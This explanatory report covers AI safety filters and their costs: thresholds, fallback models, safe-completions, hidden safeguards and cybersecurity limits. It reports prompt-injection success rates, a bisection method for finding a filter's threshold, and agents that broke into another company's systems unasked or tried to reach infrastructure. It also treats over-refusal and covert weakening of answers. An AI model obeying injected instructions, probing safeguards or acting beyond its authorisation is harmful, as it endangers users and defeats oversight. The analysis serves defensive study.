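Adding context doesn't reliably make a classifier better. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs and found no gain, while Yu's team found a significant one. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies with gains of 2 to 6 points in F1 score, and others where generic context made no difference or hurt performance. For *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had native speakers of six languages label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments within their threads. The modern language models they tested beat chance but left much room for improvement. Many of the annotators' disagreements came from defensible readings of the same comment, so even with the full thread, there isn't always one right answer.

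### The user

ChatGPT estimates users' ages and further restricts sexual content and gore if OpenAI believes a user may be under 18. This protection matters more for GPT-5.6 than for GPT-5.5. In a set of hard test conversations about gore, without outside filters, the flagship GPT-5.6 model followed OpenAI's rules 71% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* mentions age prediction only in passing and gives no error rates for it. Those rates determine how many adults the system wrongly restricts and how many minors it misses. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts would be adults. It would also treat 10 minors as adults.

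Trusted access programmes loosen the filter based on verified information about a person or organisation. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these organisations already had access to an earlier Mythos model, and Forrester also lists approved biology researchers. Anthropic's check therefore consists mostly of choosing whom to admit.

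OpenAI instead loosens the settings on its ordinary models, through one programme for security researchers and defenders and another for life-sciences organisations. Its filters normally block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. A vetted organisation can get some help of this kind, within narrow limits. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests for everyone.

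Verification lowers the prior probability of harm for users who pass it, but can raise it for everyone else. Suppose a service gets 1,000 advanced virology questions a week, one of them from an attacker. If 900 of the honest questions move to a trusted access programme, the attacker's question is now one of 100, and the chance that a question on the public service is harmful rises from 0.1% to 1%. The developer then has a better reason to block such questions there, which would also deny answers to students and independent researchers who can't join the programme.

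### The business that runs the product

A business that builds a product on an AI model often knows its users better than the model's developer does. A company that sells software to hospitals can expect questions about lethal doses that would be unusual on a children's homework site. This is one reason Google and Microsoft let customers choose their own filter levels. But these businesses also want to refuse as few requests as possible, so the AI developer needs some limits that customers can't change, such as Google's block on content that endangers children.

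OpenAI uses a similar division for models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. A business can write its own policy on when the model must ask the user to confirm an action. A travel agency might require confirmation for every booking, while a software tester might require it for almost nothing. The model must also follow OpenAI's own confirmation policy for high-risk actions, which applies across its platform. In OpenAI's tests, its flagship GPT-5.6 model scored 0.98 out of 1 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations.

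The policy works through the model's training, so if the model fails to follow it, the model acts without asking. A threshold in a separate filter applies whether or not the model follows the policy, but the filter can only use the context that the business passes on.

### Crises

Social platforms sometimes lower their thresholds for a whole region during a war or riot. The best-documented case followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems were 80% certain that it broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported these figures in The Wall Street Journal, and a letter to Meta from US senator Elizabeth Warren's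 office repeats them.

Meta has formally confirmed only part of this. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, records that the company lowered its thresholds for hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the Board that the change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. In January 2024, it also told Warren that it had lowered the confidence level for automatic action. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), Meta did not acknowledge a lower threshold for Palestinians. But a spokesperson had already defended that threshold to the Journal, so its existence is hard to doubt.

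Meta preferred to remove more content and accept more mistakes for safety reasons, because violent posts had surged and its capacity for human review was limited. In Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a spokesperson explained the 25% threshold specifically, saying that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere.

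This is an argument about the prior, the share of comments that break the rules, and Bayes' rule shows how much it would have to change. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, 40% means 2 to 3, and 25% means 1 to 3. If the scores were calibrated for normal times, the overall odds of a violation would have to have risen sixfold for a comment scored at 40% to have an 80% chance of breaking the rules, and twelvefold for one scored at 25%. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in the number of comments, not in the share that break the rules. If that share rose too little to raise the odds this much, Meta was hiding comments on weaker evidence than before.

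The scores were probably not well calibrated either. According to the Journal, Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. Warren's office adds that Meta was not using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram, because it didn't work well enough. Hostile Hebrew comments could therefore escape a check that Arabic comments faced at a lowered threshold. An earlier audit commissioned by Meta found that the company wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user during fighting in May 2021.

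Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) calls the censorship of Palestinian content systemic. The organisation documented over 1,000 cases of unjustified takedowns and other suppression, enough to show that mistakes were common but not to calculate an error rate. The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) reports that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in nine days. The company would not say how many were in each language.

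Meta had called the measures temporary, but by 11 December 2023 it had not restored the old thresholds. When its systems automatically removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules, however, it withheld the "strikes" that can lead to a suspended account. When a filter is likely to make more errors, lighter penalties can limit the harm from each one.

During riots in the United Kingdom the following summer, Meta erred in the other direction and removed too little. The riots ran from 30 July to 7 August 2024, but Meta did not designate the country a high-risk location until 6 August. By then, its automated systems had left up a post calling for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. No one at Meta looked at the post until the Oversight Board took up the case. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the Board found that the crisis measures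 came too late and asked for fixed criteria that would trigger them at once.

Meta replies in *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) that it is assessing whether this is feasible. The signals it considers include a rise in user reports and gaps in its ability to enforce its rules. Both tend to appear after harmful posts have begun to spread, so a platform that waits for them will usually act late.

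### Faked signals and group identity

An attacker can fake some kinds of context. Anyone can type "I'm a doctor", and a person who wants a dangerous answer has more reason to type it than most doctors do. An unverified claim should therefore do little to relax a filter. Verification makes lying harder, but it can't stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password, so it is still useful to monitor verified users.

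Context can still help a filter even when the attacker writes it. In the test of the exchange classifier, attackers controlled every word of their requests but found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query than against separate filters. The classifier used the request to interpret the answer without having to trust the attacker's claims.

Location is harder to fake at scale, but it can stand in for nationality, ethnicity or religion. A threshold of 25% for the Palestinian territories applied to everyone there, including people who had never posted anything hateful. Meta defended this by saying it wanted similar results in each region. Suppose 10 in 100 comments break the rules in one region and 30 in 100 in another, and the platform wants to leave only 2 violations per 100 comments visible in each. It has to catch 80% of violations in the first region and about 93% in the second. With an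 equally good classifier, the platform needs a lower threshold in the second region, which hides a larger share of the harmless comments there. It usually can't equalise both the amount of abuse people see and the risk that it wrongly silences them.

How unfair the result was depends on how many of the hidden comments were harmless. In a March 2024 letter, Senators Warren and Bernie Sanders asked Meta what percentage of Arabic posts from Palestine it had wrongly taken down and then reinstated. A high percentage compared with Hebrew posts would have been strong evidence against Meta's explanation. Human Rights Watch found over 300 cases in which users could not appeal, so the number of reinstated posts would still understate the mistakes.

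Using a group's identity as context can also help its members if that identity guides how people label the training data. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people inside and outside eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women, to rate posts about those groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often saw toxicity where insiders saw none. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders recognised.

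Existing detectors agreed with the insiders' labels on 63.6% of posts, and on 59.6% of those with added conversation. About 40% of the posts in the collection are toxic, so a detector that labeled every post harmless would do about as well. GPT-4o wrote the added conversations, so they may not represent real ones well. The team's own model, trained on the insiders' labels, beat the best existing detector by 5.5% overall and by 9% on posts with context. Better labels can reduce both false removals and missed harms, whereas lowering the threshold for one region reduces missed harms but removes more harmless posts.

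## What the system does at each level: warn, answer in part, hand over or refuse

A graduated filter has six main responses between answering a request normally and closing the user's account. Roughly from mildest to most severe, they are:

| Response | What the user sees | Harm it prevents | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The full answer and a caution | Accidents and unwelcome surprises | A few words to read |
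| General answer | An explanation without quantities, steps or working code | Help with the details that make an attack work | Has to find the details elsewhere |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model, usually with a notice | Whatever only the stronger model could have provided | A weaker answer |
| Pause | Text that stops, then resumes or ends | Harm from content that a check catches in time | A wait |
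| Refusal | No answer, sometimes with a reason | All help from this model with this request | The whole answer |
| Action against the account | Fewer capabilities, or no access | Further attempts from that account | Access for unrelated work as well |

The order is approximate, since a short pause that ends in a full answer inconveniences the user less than a weaker answer does. Warnings and general answers usually come from the protected model itself, which learned in training when to give them. Fallbacks, pauses and account actions come from separate software, and refusals can come from either. A jailbreak that overcomes the model's training can therefore remove a warning or restore the missing details, but an output classifier would still check the result.

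### Warnings

A warning helps people who might hurt themselves by accident, or who are choosing something for somebody else, such as a parent picking a book. It doesn't stop anyone who wants to do harm, because the full answer comes with it.

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) questioned six models on 200 books that people had formally tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and on 200 similar books with no such record. They used 17 prompts for each book, ranging from a request for a plot summary to a parent's question about a 14-year-old. The models refused 30 of the 40,800 requests (0.07%). Cautionary phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. Hedges such as "depends on" appeared in about 13% of answers about the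 challenged books.

The warnings carried little information. Since the study had equal numbers of the two kinds of book, a reader who saw a warning could infer only a 57% chance that the book was a challenged one. The models also mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of answers about challenged books, although the researchers estimate that about 65% of those books contain any. (A mention could also be a statement that the book has none.)

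The team detected warnings by keyword, so some of them were simply accurate answers, such as a statement that a novel has explicit scenes. The gap between the two kinds of book was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the prompt asked why people had challenged the book, which is hard to answer without using those keywords. When a prompt asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes, the models warned about both kinds of book at nearly the same rate.

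Yu and colleagues collected the answers in February 2026 from models dating from 2024 and 2025. Talking about a novel is legal and almost never dangerous, so the study can't show how these models treat riskier requests. For sensitive but harmless subjects, though, the burden on users came almost entirely from warnings, which appeared in a third of answers even when the book was uncontroversial. People who see that many warnings may stop reading them.

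### General answers and safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the wording of a request could change the outcome. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical settings needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full and recommended components when they phrased the question as an engineering problem, but refused in one line when they asked for the same information beginning with "Tell me how to".

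Safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's intent. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further requests, and two other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h). The training rewards the product:

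reward = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers something useful instead. Invented scores for three answers to the firework question show the effect:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the settings | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
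| Where to find the settings, without numbers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

GPT-5's actual answer resembled the second. It declined to give currents or resistances and offered a circuit template without numbers. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, so a professional would have to look the figures up.

The formula also lets helpfulness make up for a minor violation. If the grader gave the full answer a safety score of 0.7, that answer's reward would be 0.7, which is higher than the general answer's. The method therefore depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline content.

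OpenAI also changed its rules on illegal activity. Models now judge a request by whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than by whether the request seeks advice on wrongdoing. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions. Intent still counts if the user states it. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer in general terms.

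Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects and had another model grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, which could explain part of the gain, so the team trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Safe-completions again made answers to dual-use prompts safer, but left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones.

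In the smaller pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules gave a more independent judgment on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
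| Smaller pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the cost rule, M, the cost of a missed harm, therefore falls along with the number of misses.

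Results were more mixed for the faster model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-5 Thinking. In its system card, OpenAI credits safe-completions with significant improvements over GPT-4o on requests for illegal advice. But when testers wrapped requests about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, the new model gave safe answers 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%. The new model also did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech. Judging the output seems to help most when a user's purpose is unclear, and less when someone deliberately attacks the model.

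Later Claude models also give partial answers. Anthropic reports that in tests for the Fable 5.1 release, a user asked for a scene in a novel where a caller misleads people about where to vote. The model agreed to write it, but left out the caller's script because it would work just as well outside the novel. In another test, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but in explaining why, it described how someone could build such a list. A partial answer can therefore reveal what it was meant to withhold, especially over several turns.

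*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method, which doesn't change which requests the model refuses but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This would make false refusals less harmful but no less common.

### When fallback is the cheapest choice

Fallback reduces the cost of both errors without eliminating either. Suppose it cuts the cost of a missed harm from M to m, because the weaker model helps an attacker less, and the cost of a false refusal from F to f, because a harmless user still gets an answer. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected costs are:

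- answer in full: pM
- fall back: pm + (1 − p)f
- refuse: (1 − p)F

Fallback costs less than a full answer when (1 − p)f < p(M − m), and less than a refusal when pm < (1 − p)(F − f). It is therefore the best of the three when p lies between

f/(f + M − m) and (F − f)/(F − f + m)

With M = 1,000, m = 100, F = 10 and f = 2, this range runs from 2/902, about 0.002, to 8/108, about 0.07.

| Probability of harm | Answer in full | Fall back | Refuse | Cheapest |
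|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.1 | 10.0 | Answer |
| 0.005 | 5 | 2.5 | 9.95 | Fall back |
| 0.03 | 30 | 4.9 | 9.7 | Fall back |
| 0.2 | 200 | 21.6 | 8.0 | Refuse |

Without fallback, the same penalties would put the refusal threshold at about 0.01. Adding fallback helps harmless users whose requests score between 0.01 and 0.07, since they now get an answer. But those between 0.002 and 0.01 now get a weaker model instead of the best one. Harmless requests usually become more common as scores fall, so fallback may well leave more harmless users worse off than better off.

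The range exists only if m/M + f/F is less than 1. Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so fallback is worthwhile. If the weaker model gave an attacker 90% as much help as the stronger model, the sum would be 1.1, and the filter should either answer or refuse rather than fall back.

When a developer releases a more capable model and keeps the same fallback, M rises but m does not. As with the review band, only the bottom of the range moves, and it falls to about 0.0002 if M rises tenfold. More harmless users therefore get the weaker model, but the number who are refused does not increase.

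Developers should count in m only the harm that a refusal would have prevented. If anyone can use the older model directly, an attacker whom the newer model refuses can switch to it. Refusing then prevents almost no harm, so m is close to zero and the top of the range approaches 1. This makes fallback better than refusal for nearly every request that the older model's own safeguards would allow.

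### How Fable 5 hands requests over

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 any requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal.

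Anthropic's early figure of under 5% is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. This can be much higher than the share of requests that trigger a fallback, because a session can contain many requests. For example, if each session had 20 requests and each request independently had a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 4.9% of sessions would include one.

Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use it, have to switch fallback on. Without it, according to Anthropic's current guide, *Refusals and fallback*, their software receives an ordinary response that contains no answer and is marked as a refusal, usually with the category that triggered it. Developers can let Anthropic pick the fallback model or choose up to three themselves. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over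 from another.

The fallback model can take over in the middle of an answer. If the user sees the text as it is written, the fallback model continues from what is already on screen. Otherwise, the system discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic told developers to reset the conversation after a refusal in mid-answer.

A false flag can affect more than one answer. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model, which avoids repeating checks that would probably end the same way. A programmer who sets off the filter once may get the weaker model for questions that would have passed. These later responses name the model but lack the marker, so an app that checks only for the marker won't notify its users.

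Some requests are not handed to a second model. For example, Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning, and advises developers to change the prompt. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets a refusal.

Fallback also measurably reduces performance on harmless work. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of science and engineering tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although none of the tasks were about cybersecurity. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. Those scores measure the loss from a refusal (F) and overstate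 the loss from a fallback (f), since the older model might have completed some of the tasks.

### Attacks that succeeded on the fallback model

According to the subtitle of the same blog post, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. The system card supports this for two out of five tests. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file and the model obeys it as if the user had given it. This puts the user at risk, because the attacker may be trying to steal their data.

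The table uses Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 without its extra defences against prompt injection.

| Test | Successful attacks | How many ran on a fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | 5 of 7,124 | 1 of 5 |
| Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 9.26% of attempts | All |
| Coding, with a stronger attacker | 56.87% of attempts | All |
| Controlling a computer | 2 of 2,800 | 1 of 2 |
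| Using a web browser | 29 of 1,100 | 21 of 29 |

In the first coding test, attacks succeeded on 9.8% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so it would have had most of the successful attacks even if both models were equally vulnerable. But at the same success rate, attacks would have succeeded on about 36 of the requests Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test, about 16% of attempts involved a fallback. Around 12% of those attempts succeeded, compared with under 1% of the rest.

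Opus 4.8 may be easier to hijack, but the tests weren't designed to settle that. The company Gray Swan built the coding attacker and trained it against earlier Claude models, while Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8. The attacks may therefore have suited the fallback model better. The requests that the classifiers selected for handover may also have contained the more effective attacks. On the fixed set of attacks, which Gray Swan had selected because they worked on many models, the success rates were almost the same with and without fallback.

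Whatever the cause, users get the combined system. If the weaker model is more likely to obey a hidden instruction, m is larger than M for this kind of harm, and a fallback meant to stop one kind of attacker helps another kind. But a less capable model is not necessarily less resistant. Only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which never fell back in the first coding test. A developer can look for a fallback model that is poor at the dangerous task but good at ignoring injected instructions.

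Adding classifiers that look for injected instructions reduced the attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% in the first coding test and from 56.87% to 12.80% in the second. In the browser test, no attacks succeeded when a check on the model's actions was also added.

Fallback had a smaller effect on misuse by users. In simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused. The company points out that the older models are less able to help with anything dangerous.

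### Visible and hidden safeguards

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its 319-page system card described one safeguard that would operate without users being told. It applied to work on frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would answer these requests with no fallback, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length, including Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

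Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. In the system card, it also expressed concern that recent models could accelerate their own development.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

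By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. According to the system card's change log, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model. This addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint, because the restriction remained.

A technical argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible one lets an attacker see whether each attempt worked. Suppose someone can reword a request in 1,000 steps from plainly harmless to plainly forbidden, and the filter blocks everything past a certain step. Ten attempts are enough to find that step, since each one halves the range (2^10 = 1,024). The attacker can then ask for as much as the filter allows. To keep dangerous requests out of reach, the developer needs a wider safety margin, which causes more false refusals. Anthropic's spokesperson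 warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

With a hidden safeguard, the attacker has to test every answer to find out whether it is any good. Testing code that trains a large model can be expensive, because a flaw may appear only after a long run on many chips. But an honest engineer flagged by mistake faces the same expense. A weakened answer could waste weeks of the engineer's time, while a refusal lets them look elsewhere at once. In the cost rule, f could then be larger than F, so a hidden safeguard might do more harm to a harmless user than a refusal would.

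Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about. Data Science Dojo, a training company, summarises the critics' argument that a refusal shows users where the boundary is and a fallback lets them compare the two models, while silent weakening does neither. The uncertainty extends well beyond the 0.03%, because any developer who gets a poor answer about training a model has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Outside testers can't count false positives that look like ordinary errors. Gillespie made a similar complaint about demotion on social platforms.

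The critics have the stronger case where a wrong answer could do damage and the user can't easily check it. Hiding the exact threshold or the classifier's score would keep some information from attackers without misleading anyone about which answer they got.

A developer can also make visible safeguards more expensive to probe by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic now charges for requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output in areas where it measures few false positives: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. But at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost only $4. The charge matters more for long prompts that contain whole documents or programs. A biologist also has to pay it when the filter blocks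 a harmless question.

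## Safeguards on code generation

An AI model can produce dangerous code because a user asks for something harmful, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It can also make a mistake that lets intruders in when a user asks for something harmless, such as a login page. These problems need separate filters. A misuse filter would pass the flawed login page because the request isn't suspicious, and a scanner that looks for programming mistakes would pass well-written ransomware.

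### Why misuse is hard to see in code

A scan for security flaws produces the same list for a company's own staff as for someone planning a break-in. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, also show that a user's stated purpose is weak evidence. They sent three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in the opening remarks. All three models refused one and carried out the other. An attacker can therefore choose remarks that get a request accepted, and an honest user may be refused because of poorly chosen ones.

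The team therefore proposes to ignore stated intent and judge what the model would actually do. One of the framework's five properties is how much of an attack the answer would carry out:

| What the user asks the model to do with a private codebase | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none |
| Find common security flaws | Minimal |
| Find the flaws and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for each | Meaningful |
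| Do all that, then find vulnerable targets and attack them | Full or nearly full |

The other properties are how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the work takes, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. A filter can estimate all of these without knowing who the user is. But the ratings are expert judgments, and each developer still has to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit to defenders.

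The framework rates one request at a time, which is a weakness when the user has a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs by itself). An agent may take hundreds of steps, and reading a file or opening a network connection looks the same in an attack as in ordinary maintenance. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic described in 2025, as evidence that individually minor requests can add up to a serious attack. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers mostly on longer agentic tasks, because widespread abuse depends on such tasks.

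Long tasks also make false refusals more likely. If a filter checks each step and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a harmless task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^200). The chance is lower if false flags cluster in a few tasks, but an error rate that seems negligible in a chatbot can still be a nuisance when an agent runs long tasks.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

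Anthropic published detailed lists of tasks for its four levels of cybersecurity work when Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026:

| Level | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services on a public network, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
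| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or medical equipment | Block |

The policy treats finding a flaw more leniently than exploiting it. This follows a long-held view among security experts that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same information. Anthropic blocks exploits because they take an attacker much closer to a break-in. Security professionals also write exploits, for instance to convince a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic accepts that much of what it blocks at this level is part of their daily work.

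Some of the boundaries are very fine, such as the one between reverse-engineering malware, which is benign, and debugging it, which is prohibited. An analyst and a criminal might paste in the same malicious program and ask why one function fails. The classifier would have to infer from the rest of the conversation whether the user wants to detect the program or make it run.

The same request can also move between low and high risk over time, because its risk depends on what other models can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given attackers something new, whereas every scanner detects it today. By December, a classifier trained in June may therefore still be blocking searches that any free tool can perform.

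When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it began letting all users search for flaws in source code, as it had already done for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship much of their software. Maintainers usually have a program's source code, whereas attackers often have only the binary.

This rule is easier to apply than one about intent, since a classifier can tell source code from a binary. It is still approximate, because attackers can read the source code of open-source software too, and a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought may have only the binary.

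Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, according to Pogorelec. Professionals can apply for looser limits through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which isn't required for reviewing code or repairing known flaws. Anthropic also offers its stronger model, Mythos, through Claude Security, a narrower product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any enterprise customer can therefore use Mythos to find flaws without direct access to the model.

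### GPT-6 Astra's limits and interruptions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Fable 5.1, is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

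For everyone else, Astra's own training is the first safeguard, followed by classifiers and account reviews. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The boundary also depends on the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares most users the stricter boundary, but an honest researcher flagged by mistake will face more refusals on every later task. Neither document gives the rate of such mistakes.

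Coding agents can also set off Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions, which checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. No user had asked for the break-in, so a filter against malicious requests would not have caught it. When the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review it and continue. In software that uses Astra through the API, the task stops, so an overnight job could be left unfinished.

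OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. If the model behaved better, a larger share of these interruptions would be false alarms. In simulations based on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If unauthorised actions become that rare in real use, nearly every pause will be a false alarm unless the monitor also improves.

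### How Fable's cybersecurity filter changed

Security professionals objected to Fable 5's filter as soon as the model launched. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but CovertSwarm, a security firm, wrote the next day that for anyone running security work, "that 5% is the job". *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, reports complaints that simple code analysis set off the filter, which seemed to react to keywords.

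On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. The order required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

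According to Anthropic, this trade-off added little protection, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The retrained classifier may have mattered more for restoring access to the model than for stopping attackers. On 4 July, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests even when there was no real threat.

Some customers looked elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic then loosened the filter twice:

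| Date (2026) | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks of all kinds in under 5% of sessions |
| 12 June | Export controls | No access |
| 1 July | Retrained classifier | More false flags in coding and debugging |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: looser policy and updated classifier | About 60% fewer false positives |
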